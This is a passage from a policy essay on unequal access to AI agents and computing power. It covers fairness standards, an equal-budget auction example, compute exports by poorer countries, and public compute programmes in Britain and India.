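The leader can also spread its work over many sites. If an attacker has an independent 80% chance of disabling each of five data centres, any of which could carry on the work, it has a 33% chance of disabling all five. A large training run is hard to divide, but agents that do research can work far apart. If all five sites use software with the same flaw, however, one cyberattack could disable them together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend spreading data centres across allied countries, partly to make them more resilient. Anyone who tried to bomb the leader's compute would then have to attack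 several countries at once.

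## What would fair access mean for those with less?

Most firms, people and governments will never own a frontier data centre or be able to threaten one. They depend on the agents they can rent or download, and on how those compare with other parties' agents. Sharp and colleagues call the resulting gaps agentic inequality and divide them into three parts: whether someone has an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run.

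### Availability, quality and quantity

An agent may be on sale in a country where most people can't afford it, don't speak a language it handles well or don't know how to give it a task. Sharp and colleagues count these as limits on availability. They use "quality" to cover an agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, access to outside systems, and disposition, such as how hard it bargains. They expect reasoning and access to outside systems to matter most, since an agent that can't log in to a bank or a booking site can only give advice.

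The three parts look different for a small firm, a citizen and a poor state:

| | Availability | Quality | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, the bicycle maker | Can subscribe today, but may have nobody who can set an agent up | Rents the same models as bigger rivals, with less data of its own to connect | Hundreds of copies, against a large rival's thousands |
| A citizen claiming a tax refund | Has a free chatbot, if it works in the citizen's language | The free version may explain the form but be unable to submit it | One agent, which is enough for one claim |
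| A low-income state | May have no AI chips in the country, and many citizens offline | Might be sold a deliberately weakened export version | Too few to serve the tax office and the clinics at once |

In Britain, 24.3% of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 44.4% of those with 250 or more, according to *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Firms that were good at setting targets were more likely to adopt it, so cheaper subscriptions alone might not close the gap. The gap between rich and poor countries is far wider. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), 2.2 billion people are still offline, and low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use.

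Sharp and colleagues argue that these gaps differ from earlier digital divides because agents act as people's delegates, whereas computers and search engines are tools. If new software doubles what each clerk can do, a firm with ten clerks still does ten times as much work as a firm with one. If agents replace the clerks, the ratio depends on how many agents each firm can pay for. Agents also deal directly with one another, so someone with a weak agent can lose money to someone with a strong one, as the Haiku users did in Project Deal. Trading algorithms have competed like this for years, but agents could extend that competition to everyday dealings such as negotiating rent.

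People with few alternatives will probably rely on agents most. If an agent fails, a company can ask its lawyer, but a tenant without a lawyer may miss a deadline.

### When agents narrow a gap

Suppose a tax refund is worth $1,200, but the form is so hard that people either pay an adviser $300 or give up. A household that pays keeps $900, and one that gives up gets nothing. If a free AI agent can complete the form, both households get the full $1,200, which closes the $900 gap between them.

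Suppose that 300 families use agents to apply for 100 places at a good school. If every application improves equally, 200 children still miss out. If some families have better agents, their children may take places from the others. Agents therefore narrow gaps most reliably when one user's success doesn't hurt the others, and when an ordinary agent works about as well as the best one.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that widely available consumer agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and bargain for their users. If running models keeps getting cheaper, a start-up might also do work that once needed a large staff. Several studies found that AI assistants helped less experienced workers most, but those workers were still doing the job themselves. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this would remain true once agents handle whole jobs with little human input.

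### Paid tiers and selected users

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and a little over 50 million, or about one in eighteen, pay for it, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Stronger models and longer reasoning cost more to run, so providers have a reason beyond profit to charge for them. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to get basic agents while gaps persist in the most valuable uses, such as running large groups of agents.

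Access to some models depends on more than the ability to pay. In mid-2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to trusted organisations, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners first.

Safety is a serious argument for such limits, because equal access to a model that can help attackers could leave those with the least worse off than before. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a model to break into hospitals or banks. Releasing it to a million people would help about ten attackers, while releasing it to 200 vetted organisations would probably help none. Many of the victims would be people with no agent of their own, and a poorly funded hospital would take longest to recover.

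But the vetted organisations can also use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, which a small hospital or a poor country's tax office cannot do. If they publish fixes for widely used programs, outsiders benefit too, as long as they install them quickly. However, models can also turn published fixes into attacks, as GLM-5.3 did with fixes for Firefox, so organisations that update slowly could become easier targets.

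It would be fairer to choose members by how many people they protect as well as by how much the developer trusts them. A national computer-security team in a low-income country might defend more people than another large bank. The team would have to pass the same vetting, because a leak there would be as dangerous as one anywhere else.

The safety argument supports restricting a strong model's dangerous abilities, but not its other abilities. Anthropic partly separated the two by selling Fable, with more safeguards, to the general public. Alder loses little if its agent won't break into computers, but it would lose a lot if only its rivals could use the best model for motor design. The case for restriction also lasts only months, because once open-weight models match the restricted model's skill in cyberattacks, the restriction mostly keeps out people who obey the rules.

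### Four standards of fairness

Societies already accept that some people can afford much better lawyers than others. Sharp and colleagues ask whether societies should treat unequal access to AI agents the same way, or more strictly because one person can deploy thousands of them. The answer depends on what fairness is supposed to achieve.

Under a standard of equal access, anyone may buy the same models on the same terms. The American order that took Fable offline in June violated this standard because it singled out foreigners. A subscription sold to everyone at one price meets the standard, even though many people can't afford it. A stricter version would give everyone equally good agents, which would require stopping the rich from buying more. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps could hold back innovation, and that redistributing compute could take it from large projects that benefit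 everyone.

Under another standard, access is fair as long as everyone has enough. Sharp and colleagues call one version universal basic agency. It treats agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which people need whatever they want from life. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones or more of them.

This works well for the tax refund. It is harder to apply when agents compete, because what counts as enough depends on how good the other side's agent is. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, a buyer's share of the surplus fell when the seller had a better model, even though the buyer's agent was the same. A government that promised every tenant an adequate agent would have to improve it whenever landlords upgraded theirs, or restrict what landlords' agents could do.

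Under a third standard, everyone gets an equal budget and chooses what to spend it on. Someone who cares about medical advice can then buy more of it than someone who wants a better holiday.

All three could still leave a person or country at the mercy of whoever sets the rules. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A fourth standard would give the people affected a part in those decisions. Sharp and colleagues suggest using citizens' assemblies and polls held after discussion to find out which gaps people would accept. For a state that rents its agents, this might begin with the supplier giving notice before cutting it off, stating a reason and allowing an appeal. Fable's foreign customers had none of these protections in June. Having a say does not give anyone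 the means to run agents, so this standard can only supplement the others.

### An auction with equal budgets

The equal-budget standard comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to AI. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency, and their agents would bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and places at the front of a queue. The result passes Dworkin's envy test, and so is fair, if no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

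In a hypothetical auction, Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, which expire afterwards. The three lots are a block of computing time, a dataset and a priority slot. Ana would gain 60, 25 and 15 points from them respectively, and Ben would gain 25, 45 and 30. Each agent divides its credits among three sealed bids, and the higher bid wins each lot.

| | Ana's bids (computing, data, slot) | Ben's bids (computing, data, slot) | Ana wins | Ben wins |
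|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid what the lots are worth to them | 60, 25, 15 | 25, 45, 30 | Computing, worth 60 | Data and slot, worth 75 |
| Ben's agent chases the computing time | 60, 25, 15 | 55, 20, 25 | Computing and data, worth 85 | Slot, worth 30 |
| Ana's agent predicts Ben's bids | 26, 46, 28 | 25, 45, 30 | Computing and data, worth 85 | Slot, worth 30 |

When both agents bid what the lots are worth, the result passes the envy test. Ana would get only 40 points from Ben's lots, and Ben would get 25 from Ana's. In the second row, Ben's weak agent bids for the most popular lot, fails to get it, and has too little left for the dataset. Ben gets only 30 points from his own lots and would get 70 from Ana's.

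The last row is a more serious problem for the proposal, because equal budgets don't protect Ben from the disadvantage of a weaker agent even when that agent does nothing foolish. His agent bids exactly what each lot is worth to him, and Ana's better agent wins both of the lots it wants by bidding one credit more.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better and make better use of what they win. Dworkin's own auction repeats until nobody wants to change anything, which would help Ben if his agent could recognise its mistakes. The organisers could also give everyone the same bidding agent, or ask only what each lot is worth to each user and work out the division themselves. Under the second option, Ben's agent would not have to predict Ana's bids, though Ana's agent might exaggerate.

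People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need another way to take part. Equal budgets can also reduce the total benefit, a loss known as the price of fairness. If each of three lots is worth $90,000 to a hospital and $30,000 to a hobbyist, giving the hospital all three produces $270,000 of benefit. If the hobbyist's equal budget wins one lot, the total falls to $210,000.

The auction also covers only what people put into the shared pool. If Ana already owns 1,000 chips, equal credits still leave her far ahead. If users can sell credits for cash, she can also buy Ben's.

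Another proposal would put a price on all large-scale computation. In the model in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a company chooses its amount of computation x to minimise its model's error, 1/xᵏ, plus its running costs, ax. The best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k + 1))

If every unit of computation also uses up a tradable allowance worth b, a + b replaces a in the formula, and the company computes less. With k = 1 and b three times a, it does half as much computation. This could free chips and electricity for others. But the largest developers could buy up small firms' allowances, and those firms would then have some money but no more agents than before.

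### Selling computing power abroad

Cheap electricity may not be enough for a poor country to gain access to computing power by hosting data centres for others. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) tested this with a World Bank trade model of 85 countries. Kyrgyzstan was the cheapest potential producer, yet it has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies, though they rank in the middle on cost.

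Cheap power makes little difference because hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost of computing and sells at world prices. Production costs therefore vary by only 12–20% between countries, and expensive finance can cancel the advantage of cheap power. If investors and lenders demand a return ten percentage points higher than they do from a large cloud company in a rich country, each chip-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. For a data centre running 1,000 chips all year, the higher return would add about $2.5 million, while the cheapest power in that group would save about $600,000 compared with the most expensive.

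Foreign customers also have to trust the host country with their data. In Lokshin's model, distrust acts as a surcharge on the price and eliminates nearly all exports from developing countries to rich ones. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) notes that several inputs, including data-centre capacity and the reliability of power grids, are partly Lokshin's own estimates, so the exact ranking of countries is uncertain. The narrow range of costs is easier to believe because it follows mainly from the world price of chips.

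Exporting computing power mostly leaves out countries with unstable laws, costly credit or poor relations with buyers, which often need the income most. It may not help the host country's citizens much either, because the servers are used by foreign customers but draw on the same power and water as local people. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 chips in the United Arab Emirates uses 34.3 million litres of water a year, or about 90 litres per chip per day. Governments that use tax breaks to compete for data centres also give up part of the gain. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* mentions a tax holiday for foreign cloud companies that lasts until 2047, and warns of a race to the bottom.

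### Adopting AI or owning it

If computing costs nearly the same everywhere, as Lokshin's figures suggest, a country saves little by building its own data centres. The remaining reasons to build them are security of supply, control over data and a share of the profits.

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that these countries should concentrate on adopting AI. Many already have high public debt, and governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policies poorly. Improving governance and the conditions for firms to use AI would cost less. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* reports that Narayanan likewise said the gains come from adoption and that poorer countries should not compete to build the biggest model.

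The cost of frontier models supports this advice. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), training a single frontier model may cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, more than most low-income countries produce in a year. Reproducing older models is much cheaper. By 2026 a developer could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier, so a determined state can still have a model a few years behind the frontier. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) finds that Brazil and Mexico could import enough chips for a national model without reaching export limits. Their main constraints would be hardware efficiency and, for larger clusters, the power grid.

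Supporters of national compute reply that adoption leaves a country dependent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that training programmes, regulations and AI strategies cannot produce a large national model if the country has no chips. It cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The argument is strong for training large models but weaker for a clinic or a bicycle maker, which can rent computing power from a data centre across the border.

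The longer-term argument for ownership is about who will earn the profits. Rafael Proenca, who writes the newsletter ChatGDP, expects the owners of robots and other AI-enhanced machines to get rich if AI transforms the economy. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, therefore wants poor countries to help their firms acquire machines that produce things, and is sceptical of governments buying shares in AI companies instead. This advice is closer to the case for adoption than it first appears, because a firm can own its robots and still rent the model that controls them. How much profit the firm keeps then depends on whether several suppliers compete to provide that model.

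*AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2026 development report, recommends a middle course between dependence and self-sufficiency, in which countries use several suppliers, open-weight models and coalitions of buyers. It calls full national control a potential development trap, because a country that builds separately loses economies of scale, still has to import chips, and raises costs for others by splitting the market. If ten countries each spend $50 million training similar models, they spend $500 million in total. If they train one together for $50 million and each spends another $2 million adapting it to local languages and laws, each pays $7 million.

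A coalition would still have to agree on who hosts the model and who may switch it off. An adapted older model is also more useful for giving advice than for competing with other agents. It could help a nurse check a dose, but a trade ministry using it might have to negotiate against a richer country's frontier agents.

People without electricity, an internet connection or a suitable device can't adopt AI. The World Bank promotes "small AI", meaning cheap programs that do specific tasks on everyday devices, but somebody still has to pay to reach people whom companies find unprofitable. Axios reports that by 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity, but only about 10% of farms did. Connecting the farms took years of federal loans.

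### What public compute has achieved

Britain offers researchers and small firms computing power through its AI Research Resource. The programme began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, at a cost of £250 million. The minister Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in February 2026 that scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms could use it free.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes the resource's first evaluation, by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI compute. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but demand is now starting to strain it, partly because a government venture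 fund also offers computing time to start-ups.

The results are encouraging, but they come from asking users what a free service did for them, and some of the innovations they reported might have happened anyway. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it.

Salmon also reports an estimate by another consultancy, Technopolis, that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing. The 15% can hardly be a share of computing hours. Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in July 2025, according to a British government answer to Parliament. Running nonstop, they would provide fewer than 50 million chip-hours a year, little more than 0.1% of the 33 to 40 billion that Technopolis gives for demand. The 15% probably reflects how respondents to Technopolis's survey divided their computing use, and Technopolis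 warns that users of the national machines were likely to be over-represented.

The government plans to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030. Technopolis expects demand to grow about thirtyfold by 2031, so the public share could shrink even if the plan succeeds. Free supercomputers can support research that would otherwise not happen, such as a simulation of Alder's new motor, but they are far too small to supply a country's firms with agents.

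India subsidises the use of chips that private companies supply. By August 2026 the government's IndiaAI programme had brought in more than 38,000 chips, which start-ups and researchers can use for about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar (Sahdev, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, 2026). The programme had approved 9.3 million subsidised chip-hours for 237 projects and had led to 62 prototypes and 20 working systems (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026).

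All 38,000 chips could supply 9.3 million hours in about ten days. The official figure may leave out the computing time for 20 national models that the government also supports, but it still suggests that India's developers lacked more than cheap chips. In October Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the companies supplying the chips would probably offer capacity to foreign customers too. Sahdev argues that the programme spends too much on chips, which take over 40% of its budget and get cheaper without any help, and too little on collecting data in India's many languages. Companies elsewhere have little reason to pay for that data.

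Public compute of this kind favours people who can already write a good proposal and manage a technical project. It is also limited to domestic projects. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* says that every project must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. A British citizen who needs an agent can at least ask the government for one, but a low-income state has nobody comparable to ask because, as the World Bank points out, no established global institution redistributes on a large scale between countries.

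Governments could change that rule without giving up much computing power. If Britain reserved 5% of Isambard-AI for researchers in low-income countries, those researchers would have about 270 chips all year, enough for roughly 60 projects of the average size India has approved.
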